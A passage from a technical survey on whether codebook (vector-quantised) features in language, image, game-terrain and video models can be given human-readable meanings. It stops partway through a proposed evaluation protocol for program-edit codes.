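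The codebooks reduced the Wikipedia model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5% to 46.7%, which is about the accuracy of a model with 160 million parameters instead of 410 million. The story model's accuracy fell less, from 59.3% to 57.9%. The Wikipedia model also generated text at less than half its normal speed, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

### Sparse autoencoders

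A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's internal activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a large learned list. Researchers use it for much the same purpose as codebook features, but its features vary in strength, whereas a code is either on or off.

Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes are easier to interpret because they are either on or off. If a "fire" feature has a strength of 0.5, the text may be slightly about fire, or the number may reflect the model's uncertainty. Many features with small strengths could also carry information that someone examining only the strongest would miss, whereas an inactive code contributes nothing. But strength is useful for gradual properties, such as how positive a review is, which a codebook would need several codes to express. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that one code can still represent several things.

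Sparse autoencoders have a practical advantage over codebook features because researchers can usually train them without altering the original model. When Tamkin and colleagues kept the Wikipedia model fixed and trained only the codebooks, its accuracy fell to 31%. The codes therefore explain a retrained model, which may work differently from the original. The case for codes over sparse autoencoders is also mainly theoretical, since the experiments compared codes with single neurons, which are easier to beat.

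## Codes for game terrain and for edits to generated images

In most image models with a codebook, each code describes one small patch. VQGAN, a descendant of the VQ-VAE with extra training for realistic detail, typically divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid and gives each patch a code. To make a face smile, a person would have to change all the codes around the mouth, and the right codes would depend on the face, the lighting and the camera angle.

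### Why patch codes make poor edit menus

In *EdiBERT*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021) tested how closely VQGAN's codes are tied to places in the image. They encoded an image with and without a grey mask over part of it, then compared the two grids of codes. The codes that changed most were inside the mask or very close to it. Some codes farther away also changed, because the encoder uses a large area of the image to choose each code.

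The EdiBERT paper also copies a block of codes from one image into another, and the copied part appears at the matching place, as in a collage. These illustrations show, without measuring it, that a patch code mostly controls what appears in one spot. In EdiBERT, the user marks an area or draws a rough scribble, and a Transformer fills in suitable codes, so the user doesn't have to choose them.

The codebooks are also far too large for a person to use as menus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model for text and images whose image codebook has 131,072 codes and was trained only to rebuild pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 1,024 codes. Fixing codebook collapse, in which most codes go unused, would give a person even more codes to learn. VQGAN used only 5.9% of a codebook of 16,384, or about 970 codes, but the method in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook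 Utilization* (2025) uses all of them.

### Explaining patch codes with CORTEX

In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which codes matter for a given subject. Their method, CORTEX, starts with a classifier that predicts the subject of an image from its grid of code vectors. They trained the classifier on a million VQGAN images from 1,000 categories, and the best version named the right category 53% of the time.

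CORTEX then measures how strongly the prediction depends on each position. If f(E) is the probability of "candle" for a grid E, the importance of position j is

$$\max_k \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(E+\epsilon_l)}{\partial E_{k,j}}\right|,$$

where k runs over the numbers in the code vector and each ε_l is a little random noise. Averaging over noisy copies makes the result less dependent on one exact grid. For each category, the method takes the 20 most important codes in every image and keeps the 100 that come up most often.

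Some codes mark features that are easy to name. One repeatedly marks the flame in pictures of candles, and another marks the red crown of a bird called the black grouse. To test the lists, the researchers masked the matching patches and gave the images to separate classifiers. Masking about 42 of the 256 patches reduced the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 56.1% to 9.5%. Masking the 100 most common codes for each category, without using the importance scores, covered about 64 patches but lowered accuracy only to 14.2%. Another classifier, ViT-B/16, lost less than 10 percentage points with either list.

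CORTEX can also search for codes that turn one subject into another. Yang and colleagues used it on 500 pictures of birds, replacing the codes in a 4-by-4 block to make each bird look like a different species. A separate classifier's average probability for the new species rose from 0.016 to 0.178, while its average probability for the original species fell from 0.795 to 0.505. The original species usually remained the more likely of the two. CORTEX also had to search for a new combination of 16 codes for each picture, so there is no "goldfinch" code that a user could apply to other birds.

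The method is more useful for analysing a model's output. In the images that DALL-E mini, a text-to-image model, generated for the prompt "a doctor in the hospital", codes associated with white doctors appeared an average of 8.55 times per image, compared with 2.32 for codes associated with black doctors. This is evidence of bias even though no single code means "white doctor".

### Codes that describe the whole picture

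A code that isn't tied to one patch of an image can have a wider effect. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies TiTok, which compresses an image into a sequence of 32 codes from a codebook of 4,096. Each code can hold information about the whole image.

They found that certain positions in the sequence control certain properties. For example, they blurred the background of a photograph by copying the code at one position from a blurred picture, which could show something different. Lighting and sharpness also transferred reliably, but a subject's pose transferred only sometimes.

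This is close to a usable edit, but its name describes the position rather than the code, since the same code number at another position would do something else. The user also needs a reference picture or has to try up to 4,096 codes at the right position.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, train directly for this kind of swap. They mix parts of the sequences from two images, decode the mixture, and require a second network to recover the mixed sequence from the decoded image. This forces the decoder to use every part of the sequence, much as CADDY's mutual-information loss kept its actions in use. But the sequences consist of continuous vectors, so a user has no list of codes to choose from.

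### Style and structure in Minecraft

In *Procedural Content Generation in Minecraft via Disentangled Representation Learning Models*, Merino, Zhang and Togelius (2025) built codebooks that people could read from the start. Minecraft is a game with worlds made of cubic blocks, such as stone, sand and water. The researchers collected 11,119 pieces of natural terrain, each 24 blocks long, wide and high, with 42 types of block.

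They assumed that terrain has two separate aspects, structure and style. Structure is which positions contain a block and which contain air. Style is the palette of block types, such as the mixture of sand and water in a beach. Replacing every block with 1 and all air with 0 gives the exact structure, and the whole design depends on being able to compute it this way. The two aspects don't have to be independent, and in Minecraft they aren't, because leaves and logs usually come in the shape of a tree.

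The encoder reduces each piece of terrain to a grid of 6 by 6 by 6 cells. Each cell covers 64 blocks and gets two codes, one from a codebook of 32 for structure and one from a codebook of 16 for style. The decoder then works in two stages:

1. The first network receives only the structure codes and predicts where the blocks are. Its training target is the terrain reduced to ones and zeros.
2. The second network receives this predicted shape and the style codes, and predicts the type of every block.

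A stop-gradient between the stages prevents errors in block type from changing the first network. The structure codes therefore have to describe shape, and the style codes have to supply what the shape leaves out. Another loss term pushes the two chosen code vectors towards being at right angles to each other, but this alone wouldn't determine which codebook describes shape.

Merino and colleagues kept the codebooks small mainly so that people could use them. They also hoped that fewer codes would force each to have a consistent meaning. They cite Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), who found in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* that the codes of a model trained on the game Crafter were inconsistent and not reliably distinct.

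### Labels for the terrain codes

To label a structure code, the researchers collected every 4-by-4-by-4 chunk that the decoder produced from it and displayed the five most common shapes. For a style code, they counted the blocks of each type and named the code by hand. The code they called "Ocean" produced 96% water, and "Desert" produced 54% sandstone and 33% sand.

Other codes are less distinct. Four of the 16 style codes are called "Stone 1" to "Stone 4", and each produces more than 92% stone. A figure comparing the style codes omits five because they look too similar. Much of the training terrain is underground stone, so the network may have used the extra codes for small differences in a very common material. By contrast, "Trees, and Sand" mixes leaves, water, logs and sand in similar amounts. Rare blocks have no code of their own, and the model often gets them wrong.

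The paper's abstract mentions intervention-based metrics, but its only score for separation is the normalised mutual information between the two codebooks:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(Z_{\text{style}};\, Z_{\text{structure}})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(Z_{\text{style}}) + H(Z_{\text{structure}})\big)}.$$

Here I is the mutual information and H is the entropy. A low score is better for these codebooks because they should describe different things, whereas GLASS's codes needed a high score on this measure to match known actions. The best model scored 0.1933. If each codebook had two equally common codes, a score of about 0.19 would mean that someone who knew the structure code could guess the style code correctly 75% of the time instead of 50%.

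This score measures how often codes occur together, without changing any of them, so it partly reflects the terrain itself. Solid underground chunks are mostly stone, so even perfectly separate controls would score above zero. Two codebooks could also score zero even if each controlled some mixture of shape and material. A more direct measure would change only the style codes and count how many of the 13,824 positions switch between block and air.

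The researchers show the interventions as pictures instead. When they gave every cell the same style code, the terrain mostly kept its shape, even when the result was a mountain made of leaves. They also placed style codes in a spiral across a map, and the new materials followed the spiral. The training data contained nothing like these results, so the pictures are good evidence that the style codes work in unfamiliar combinations.

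### Building terrain by writing codes

A person edits a map by writing new codes into chosen cells of the small grid. The researchers built a grassy mountain by combining structure code 12 (a solid chunk) with structure code 31 (a slope) and giving both a grass style. They made a tall tree by stacking several cells with structure code 19 and the "Tree" style. Digging a tunnel required only structure codes. Because water counts as a block, the ground could turn into a river without changing shape, so that edit required only style codes.

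In a harder test, the person tried to recreate two maps from scratch, using only the labels and a view of the finished terrain, with several chances to revise. The results looked close to the originals but used far fewer codes. For the first map, the encoder had used 14 style codes and 24 structure codes, while the person used five and four. For the second, the encoder had used 15 and 28, and the person three and four.

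This shows that the labels are useful enough to plan with. It also suggests that many of the codes add only small details or duplicate others. But the test covered only two maps and had no score for how well the copies matched, and the editors were researchers who knew the system. Someone who had only played Minecraft might find "Ocean" obvious but struggle to choose among 32 shapes.

The researchers built much of the meaning into the model. They chose to use one codebook for shape and one for material, defined shape for the network, and wrote the style names. Training determined which palettes and shapes got codes. That is still useful, since nobody defined an ocean for the network, but it is weaker evidence that a VQ-VAE learns human categories without help.

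### Putting an image generator's codes in order

Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, took almost the opposite approach, starting with trained image generators and then looking for meaning in their latent spaces. The generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image. The main one, StyleGAN2, first converts the random vector into a latent vector w of 512 numbers, and nearby values of w usually give similar images.

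The researchers left the generator unchanged and fitted a codebook to its latent vectors. The numbering in an ordinary codebook is arbitrary, so code 5 may have nothing in common with code 6. Space-filling vector quantisation (SFVQ) arranges the codes along a path that bends through the latent space, so that consecutive codes tend to produce related pictures.

It does this by matching each latent vector x to a point on the line between two consecutive codes, not to a code itself:

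$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda)\,c_j + \lambda\,c_{j+1}.$$

For each batch of training examples, the method picks random values of λ between 0 and 1, which gives one point on every line. It finds the point nearest to x and moves the two codes at the ends of that line to reduce the squared distance.

Suppose three codes are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 4), and λ is 0.5 on both lines. The candidate points are then the midpoints, (2, 0) and (4, 2). A latent vector at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from (2, 0) and 5 from (4, 2), so it matches (2, 0), and training moves codes 1 and 2 upwards. Because λ keeps changing, any point on a line may have to represent real data. Points on a line through an empty region would represent the data badly, so training tends to keep the whole path in regions that contain latent vectors.

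Training begins with four codes and repeatedly doubles the number, up to 4,096 in these experiments. Each new code starts close to an existing one, at 0.99c_i + 0.01c_{i+1}, so it doesn't begin in an empty region.

The ordering is clear in a generator trained on ten classes of small images. With 64 codes, pictures of the same class are mostly grouped together on the path, and cats are next to dogs. Horses take up about a quarter of the codes because their latent vectors varied most. With 32 codes for faces, the order is looser, but codes 6 and 7 both show babies, codes 13 to 16 show hats, and the head turns gradually from code 27 to code 31.

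### From two neighbouring codes to an edit

To find an edit, a user looks through the pictures in order and picks two neighbours that differ in one clear way. If the only obvious difference is the angle of the head, the line between the two codes probably represents rotation. The user can then add the same difference to the latent vector of any other face:

$$w' = w + \sigma\,(c_{i+1} - c_i).$$

σ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value reverses the edit. The user also has to choose which layers of the generator receive the new vector, because early layers affect the overall shape and later ones affect details such as colour.

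This is the Edit-VQVAE's subtraction in reverse, because in SFVQ the codes describe pictures and the difference between two codes describes the edit.

Vali and Bäckström present needing only one inspection as a major advantage. Other methods produce a list of directions that the user has to try one at a time, while with SFVQ the user can guess from the pictures what each direction will do. But the inspection can be long. They found rotation with only four codes and age with 64, while they found smiles, hair colour and baldness on the path with 4,096 codes. They don't report how many of that path's 4,095 lines correspond to an edit that a person could name.

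Adding the same vector to different images can produce different visible changes. A direction found from a man putting on a hat also gave women hats, but of a different kind. Directions found from wolves and cats often worked on dogs, though some failed for certain animals.

### Comparing SFVQ with other directions

The researchers compared their directions with those from three earlier methods. GANSpace applies PCA to the latent vectors, SeFa derives directions from the generator's weights, and LatentCLR trains a network to find directions with distinguishable effects. Unlike PCA's directions, SFVQ's lines can meet at any angle, which may help when the natural edits overlap.

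Twenty people each ranked edits of five random faces by how convincingly each edit made the named change while keeping everything else the same, especially the person's identity. SFVQ did best for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race. It was about level with GANSpace for rotation and with SeFa for gender.

Automatic tests gave a more mixed result. The researchers moved 1,000 latent vectors 20 steps each way along every direction and used existing classifiers to score seven attributes in the resulting pictures. They then correlated each attribute's score with the step number and scaled the seven correlations to add up to 1. The table gives the share for the intended attribute. A dash means the method had no direction for that attribute.

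| Direction | SFVQ | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 | – |
| Age | 0.37 | – | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Race | 0.52 | – | 0.37 | – |
| Rotation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

SFVQ is clearly ahead on gender and race, but not on smile or rotation. Its smile direction also had a share of 0.31 for gender, so it did not change the smile alone. These shares measure how steadily an attribute changes rather than how much, so an attribute that rises slightly at every step can correlate as strongly as one that changes completely.

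Another classifier scored, from 0 to 1, whether the face still looked like the same person. After 17 to 20 steps, SFVQ scored 0.83 for hair colour, compared with 0.36 to 0.51 for the others. For rotation it scored 0.40, far below LatentCLR's 0.75. The researchers point out that LatentCLR changes the face less overall, which makes identity easier to preserve.

The human rankings are therefore the best evidence. They cover 100 faces, and the judges had to consider both the intended change and its side effects. However, the judges knew the name of each edit in advance, so they tested whether a direction matched its name, not whether they would have chosen that name themselves. The researchers had also already selected the directions that looked useful.

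### Separate codes for an object's properties

In *Neural Language of Thought Models*, Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024) use codes for the properties of individual objects. Their Semantic VQ-VAE learns without labels from pictures of simple scenes, such as a teal ball beside a grey cylinder.

It first uses a method called slot attention to divide the picture into objects, with one vector for each. It then cuts each vector into equal blocks and quantises each block with its own codebook. All the objects share these codebooks, so if block 7 describes the colour of the ball, it must also describe the colour of the cylinder.

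With c colours and s shapes, coding colour and shape separately requires only c + s codes, while giving each whole object one code would require c × s. One of the test datasets has 7 colours and 12 shapes, so it needs 19 codes instead of 84. When Wu and colleagues used a single block for the whole object, the model couldn't reconstruct the scenes.

The researchers examined the blocks by changing one code of one object at a time and rebuilding the picture. In their sample scene, the other objects stayed the same. Block 7 changed only the colour, and a given code seemed to produce the same colour on both the ball and the cylinder, although in one case the cylinder disappeared. Block 1 moved the object left or right. Block 3 changed both the object's size and its distance from the camera, which the researchers suggest is because closer objects look bigger.

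As a further check, they ran 1,000 pictures through the encoder and grouped the objects that received the same code. For the three codes shown from block 7, the objects shared a colour, and for three from block 3, the objects shared a size. The evidence about individual properties comes only from examples like these, with no measure of how many codes are consistent.

The numerical results are an indirect test of the codes. In an odd-one-out task, a second network had to find which of four objects had a colour or shape that the other three lacked. It was trained on some colours and shapes, then tested on new ones. It was right 99.1% of the time with the Semantic VQ-VAE's code vectors, 67.6% with a similar model's continuous vectors, and 55.6% with an ordinary VQ-VAE's code vectors.

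But when the second network received only the code numbers, accuracy fell to 46.8%. Wu and colleagues explain that two codes can both mean "blue", and only their vectors show that they are similar. Codebooks with fewer than 32 codes produced black images, even though the dataset had only 7 colours and 12 shapes. A person choosing from these codes would probably find several for the same colour.

### Three ways to give codes a meaning

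The Minecraft design gives the clearest controls, but it requires a property that a computer can extract from the training data. One simple rule separates blocks from air, but no such rule exists for the age of a face, so using the design to control age would need labels or another trained model.

The Semantic VQ-VAE requires less knowledge in advance. It is built on the assumption that scenes contain objects with shared properties, but training determines which block represents which property. The mixing of size and distance is a drawback of this approach. The model has also worked mainly on artificial scenes, and it is less clear how it would divide up a landscape or a face.

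SFVQ can use an existing generator of realistic images and works without assumptions about which properties matter. But a person has to work out what the codes mean, and a particular edit may not be on the path. SFVQ is the only one of the three whose edits were judged by people outside the project, so we know most about how well it works in practice.

A terrain or object code sets a property to a fixed value, such as "ocean" or "purple", so to make an object slightly larger, the user needs to know its current size and choose a code accordingly. SFVQ's directions suit relative edits such as "turn the head further", because the user can add the same direction to any face.

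Other image models represent the change itself, as the Edit-VQVAE does for programs. *EditCLIP* (Wang, Cvejic and colleagues, 2025) encodes a picture and its edited version together, then uses the result to make the same edit to another picture. Its representation is continuous, so the user supplies an example instead of picking from a list. *TAGE* (2024) uses a codebook for directions of change in a GAN, but it aims to make the generated images more reliable, not to give people edits they can name.

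## Tests of whether a code means one thing

Much of the evidence on edit codes consists of examples the researchers chose. A stronger test is to take changes that people have labelled by edit type and count how often each code occurs with each type.

### Purity and split edit types

Suppose programmers label 100 program edits, and the network gives each edit one of three codes.

| | Use a heap | Exit a loop early | Read input with `map` | Total |
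|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Code 2 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 20 | 4 | 100 |

A common score for such a table is purity, the share of edits we would label correctly if we gave each code its most common type. If n_kt is the number of edits with code k and type t, and N is the total, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_t n_{kt}.$$

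Purity here is (38 + 38 + 18)/100, or 94%. But codes 1 and 2 both stand for "use a heap", and reading input with `map` has no code of its own. The baseline is also high, because labelling every edit "use a heap" would be right 76% of the time.

We can detect the split by reversing the calculation and counting the edits that have their type's most common code. These make up (38 + 18 + 2)/100, or 58%, of all the edits, but only 50% of the heap edits. *HuBERT* (2021), a paper on a speech model, calls this score cluster purity and notes that it typically falls as the number of codes grows.

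The gap between the two scores can be very large. *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) reports both for a speech model whose features were grouped into 500 clusters by k-means. The purity was 68.5%, but the reverse score was 9.3%. English has around 40 phonemes, so there were about a dozen clusters per phoneme on average, and the reverse score was bound to be low.

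Larger codebooks also tend to score higher on purity, which would reach 100% if every edit had its own code. Chorowski and colleagues found that their speech codes predicted phonemes more accurately as the codebook grew, reaching 64.5% with 32,768 codes. Labelling every moment as silence would have scored 16%.

Mutual information measures how many bits the code C gives us about the edit type T:

$$I(C;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid C).$$

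In the table, the entropy of the edit type is 0.951 bits, and 0.363 bits remain once we know the code, so the mutual information is 0.588 bits. Researchers normalise it in two ways:

$$\frac{I(C;T)}{H(T)} = 0.62, \qquad \frac{2\,I(C;T)}{H(C)+H(T)} = 0.48.$$

If we merge codes 1 and 2, purity stays at 94% and the first ratio stays at 0.62, because the merged code is just as informative about the edit type. The second ratio rises to 0.70, because it is lower when there are unnecessary codes. *Voice Conversion Based Speaker Normalization for Acoustic Unit Discovery* (2021) prefers the second ratio for this reason when comparing models with different numbers of codes.

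Perplexity, 2 to the power H(C), can be computed without labels. In the table it is 2.87, close to the maximum of 3, even though one code is redundant. It can reveal codebook collapse, but it can't distinguish useful codes from duplicates.

### Agreement between raters and training runs

When no labels exist, people can name what each code does. The Fleiss' kappa for CADDY's tennis clips reflected both disagreement between viewers and inconsistency in the actions. We can separate the two by calculating agreement twice, once for raters who judge the same output and once for raters who judge different outputs of the same code.

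Suppose a code adds a heap to half of the programs and renames functions in the other half. Raters who see the same output might always agree on what the code did, but raters who see different outputs would agree only about half the time. This gap shows that the code's effect is inconsistent. If agreement is low even on the same output, people can't reliably name the effect.

A code should also reappear when researchers train the model again from a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights. The numbering is arbitrary, so code 5 in one run may correspond to code 31 in another. If k_i and k′_i are the codes that two runs give to edit i, we can try every one-to-one matching π between the codebooks and keep the best:

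$$S = \max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\pi(k_i) = k'_i].$$

Results from a related method suggest that this test would be hard to pass. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with different seeds. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

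Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that reappeared across runs accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The others had little effect individually, but together they reflected structure that also reappeared, though each run divided it differently. Edit codes could behave the same way. If codes 5 and 9 in one run cover the same edits as codes 12 and 40 in another, but divide them differently, the group is stable even though the individual codes are not.

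Changing the codebook size is a similar test. If a model with 128 codes mostly splits the categories of a model with 64, the larger categories are probably real. If it sorts the edits completely differently, the names people gave to the 64 codes depend on an arbitrary choice of codebook size.

### Nudges and code swaps

All of these scores except the raters' votes measure how the encoder sorts existing edits, as Δ-Acc does for video. A person who picks a code uses the decoder, so we also need interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect on the output.

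Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, compared six kinds of VAE on five image datasets, with three seeds each. Their effect score measures how much the output changes when they alter one number in the latent vector:

$$\mathrm{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|D(z) - D(\tilde z_i)\|^2.$$

D is the decoder, and z̃_i is the latent vector z with its i-th number set to a new value between −3 and 3. On dSprites, a set of small images of simple shapes, the five continuous models averaged between 5.0 and 8.2, while the VQ-VAE averaged 0.166.

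Roy and colleagues explain that the quantiser absorbs the changes. In the earlier three-code example, the encoder's output of (0.8, 0.3) was nearest to the code at (1, 0). If we raise the second number to 0.7, the nearest code is still (1, 0), so the decoder receives the same vector and its output does not change. At 0.9, the nearest code becomes (0, 1), and the whole effect appears at once.

The score therefore depends on whether a nudge reaches the boundary between two codes, not on what the codes mean, which makes the test unsuitable for a discrete latent. The VQ-VAE also had the lowest reconstruction loss on dSprites, so its codes must have carried plenty of information about the images.

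The snapping isn't complete either, since some nudges evidently crossed a boundary. The paper describes the VQ-VAE's scores as near zero, but they averaged 9.4 on 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured 3D scenes, compared with 18.8 to 22.9 for the continuous models.

None of this shows that the codes were meaningful. The VQ-VAE also scored lowest on a measure of how closely each latent number matches a single property of the image, which doesn't involve nudging. But this measure also examines one number at a time, rather than the whole vector that makes up a code.

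Roy and colleagues propose "codebook index swap" interventions, or code swaps, as future work. The squared difference between the outputs would show how large a swap's effect is, but not what kind of effect it is. For that, people have to label the outputs. If T(x, k) is the edit type that raters see when the decoder applies code k to input x, then the consistency of code k over n inputs is

$$c_k = \max_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[T(x_i,k)=t].$$

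This is purity again, but for edits that the code produced.

A failed swap is weak evidence about a code's meaning if the edit doesn't suit the input. For example, a code for heaps has no use in a program that only adds two numbers, and the decoder may never have trained on such a combination. Researchers should therefore decide which inputs suit an edit before they see the outputs, since deciding afterwards would let them excuse every failure.

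### Eight codes for a video model's features

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tested codes by comparing how often they occur in different kinds of video. Liu trained a codebook of eight codes on the features of V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, and kept V-JEPA 2 itself fixed.

The data were 48 clips of five actions, with at most ten clips per action. Each clip produced 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch at each of eight time steps. Liu compared pairs of actions using the chi-squared statistic:

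$$\chi^2 = \sum_{c,k}\frac{(O_{ck}-E_{ck})^2}{E_{ck}}.$$

O_ck is how often code k occurred in action c, and E_ck is how often it would occur if codes and actions were unrelated. The table also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Actions | Intended difference | Mutual information | Divergence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
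| Archery and bowling | Grip | 0.036 bits | 0.190 | 0.0001 |
| Kite flying and high jump | Shape of object | 0.036 bits | 0.190 | 0.0001 |
| Marching and archery | Timing of movement | 0.117 bits | 0.343 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The codes hardly distinguish the actions, even though the p-values look decisive. Code 5 was the most common code for all five actions. Nearly all the archery was code 5. Bowling was about 90% code 5, and the rest was code 4. Marching was about 70% code 5, 20% code 4 and 10% code 3.

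Liu's method gives each clip a single code, the most common one among its vectors. With about ten clips per action, the 10% of bowling in code 4 is roughly one clip. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated vectors from the same clip as independent, and that the real sample size is closer to the number of clips. If three of ten marching clips and none of ten archery clips had a code other than 5, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Even the strongest result may therefore not be statistically significant when whole clips are tested.

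Some of the other checks were also weak. Each clip received the same code in all 20 repeated runs, but Liu points out that this was guaranteed because nothing in the process was random. An earlier design, which averaged the patches in each time step, found no significant difference between archery and bowling (p = 0.357). Liu had technical reasons for the change, but a result that appears only after a redesign needs confirmation on new videos.

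The actions also differ in more than the intended way. Archery and bowling have different backgrounds, for example, as Liu notes.

Liu's most general warning is that quantisation can impose boundaries on smooth data. Suppose edits shorten programs by 0 to 80 lines, spread evenly. Eight codes could divide this range into steps of ten lines, and the mutual information between the code and the number of lines removed would be high. But an edit that removes 39 lines would get a different code from one that removes 41, and programmers wouldn't normally call those different edit types. Liu suggests checking for this problem by looking for clusters in the continuous vectors.

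### Null models

A null model shows what score we would expect if some part of the explanation were missing. Three are useful for edit codes.

The simplest way to test whether a score could be due to chance is to keep the labels where they are, reassign the codes at random and recalculate the score, perhaps 1,000 times. In the heap example, shuffled codes would have a purity of about 76%, so 94% would still be well above chance. The shuffling must move whole clips, or all the edits for one contest problem, together. Otherwise it would again wrongly treat related examples as independent. Liu instead used random noise as a baseline, which tests whether the codebook favours some codes when its input has no structure, but not whether the link between codes and actions could be due to chance. Liu recommends shuffling for future work.

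The second null model uses features from an untrained encoder. We take an encoder with its random starting weights, calculate the difference in features for each pair of programs, and group the differences into 64 clusters with k-means. Even an untrained network preserves some properties of its input, such as length and common tokens. If its clusters match edit types as well as the trained codes do, training has not improved the match.

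For the third, we train the same model without a codebook, take steps to prevent posterior collapse, and then sort its continuous latent vectors into 64 clusters. A user can control this model too, by giving the decoder the centre of a cluster. SAVP+, one of the baselines for CADDY, worked this way, and its actions were less meaningful than CADDY's. If the clusters do as well as the codes, the codes may still be good edit types, but not because of the codebook.

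### When data can determine the factors

Better tests can detect bad codes, but they can't guarantee that training will find good ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the data can't guarantee this either when the latent variables are two or more independent continuous factors. For any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets mix all the factors together but have exactly the same distribution, and a model can generate the same data from them.

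Suppose pictures vary in two ways, the position z₁ and the brightness z₂ of an object, and both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Define

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Then u and v are also independent standard Gaussians, and we can recover position and brightness from them. A model that uses u and v fits the pictures equally well, but changing u alters both properties at once. We can't tell from the pictures alone which pair is right, so some other property of the model or the data has to distinguish them.

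Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using 50 seeds for each setting. The training objective explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

A single codebook has a different ambiguity, because a code can change meaning from one input to another. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proves conditions under which this can't happen for latent actions. With unlimited data, each real action gets exactly one code everywhere, and different actions get different codes, if:

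1. the effect of each action changes continuously with the current frame;
2. different actions always have different effects;
3. the frames in which each action occurs form one connected region;
4. every two actions share at least one frame in which either could occur.

The proof uses an encoder that gives each code a probability that changes continuously with the frames. Training forces every probability to be 0 or 1. A probability can't jump from 1 to 0 as the frames change gradually, so the code for "left" stays the same throughout a connected region.

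Codes might fail when the conditions don't hold. Frames from two games may form separate regions, so "left" could have a different code in each game. Walking into a wall has the same effect as standing still, which breaks the second condition. The theorem also assumes that only the action affects the next frame, and it doesn't cover programs, whose text can't change continuously. Lachapelle conjectures that an ordinary VQ-VAE, whose encoder can jump between codes, may learn inconsistent codes even when all four conditions hold.

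*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* shows that once varied players and continuity have determined the actions except for their numbering, a small amount of labelled data is enough to determine the numbering.

*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can recover ranges of continuous factors when sudden changes in the density of the data separate those ranges. For example, a dataset might have many objects just under 5 cm wide and few just over it, whatever their colour. A smooth transformation can stretch and bend the data but can't remove this drop. The result requires every factor to have such jumps, and the jumps must together form a suitable grid. Boundaries of this kind are real features of the data, unlike the steps of ten lines in the earlier example. But an ordinary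 VQ-VAE has no term for finding jumps, and the result doesn't cover factors that are discrete to begin with.

### Evidence that quantisation helps

Quantisation might supply the bias towards meaningful factors that training may need. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) gave each latent number its own codebook of ten values and strongly penalised large network weights. Each vector is then built from reusable values, and the decoder does best if each value has the same effect wherever it appears.

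One study measured modularity, which is 1 when each latent number carries information about only one property of the image. Averaged over four datasets, the study's model scored 0.76, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary VQ-VAE and 0.40 for an autoencoder without quantisation. The model's score fell to 0.63 without the weight penalty, and to 0.68 when all the latent numbers shared one codebook.

This is good evidence that quantisation can help, but most of it concerns a different design from the Edit-VQVAE's. The Edit-VQVAE has one list of 64 vectors, and training can move each vector independently, so the codes don't share parts. A design closer to the one Hsu and colleagues tested would build 64 codes from three codebooks of four values each (4³ = 64).

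The properties in their test images also took discrete values, which suits a quantised model. Hsu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works so well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, reports that the choice of measure can change which models appear to separate the factors.

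### A protocol for 64 edit codes

The following test would show whether a 64-code model of program edits has learned edit types. It needs a dataset with many problems, such as PIE, and programs that keep their real names so that they can run.

1. **Hold out problems.** Set aside 200 problems, 50 for naming the codes and 150 for testing them. Train the model with five seeds on the rest, and train a continuous model to cluster afterwards. Fix every pass mark in advance.
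2. **Name the codes.** Choose one of the five runs at random and apply each code to 20 programs from the naming problems. Three programmers who did not build the model write a name for each code separately. A code fails if no two of them describe the same edit. Another person merges names that mean the same thing.
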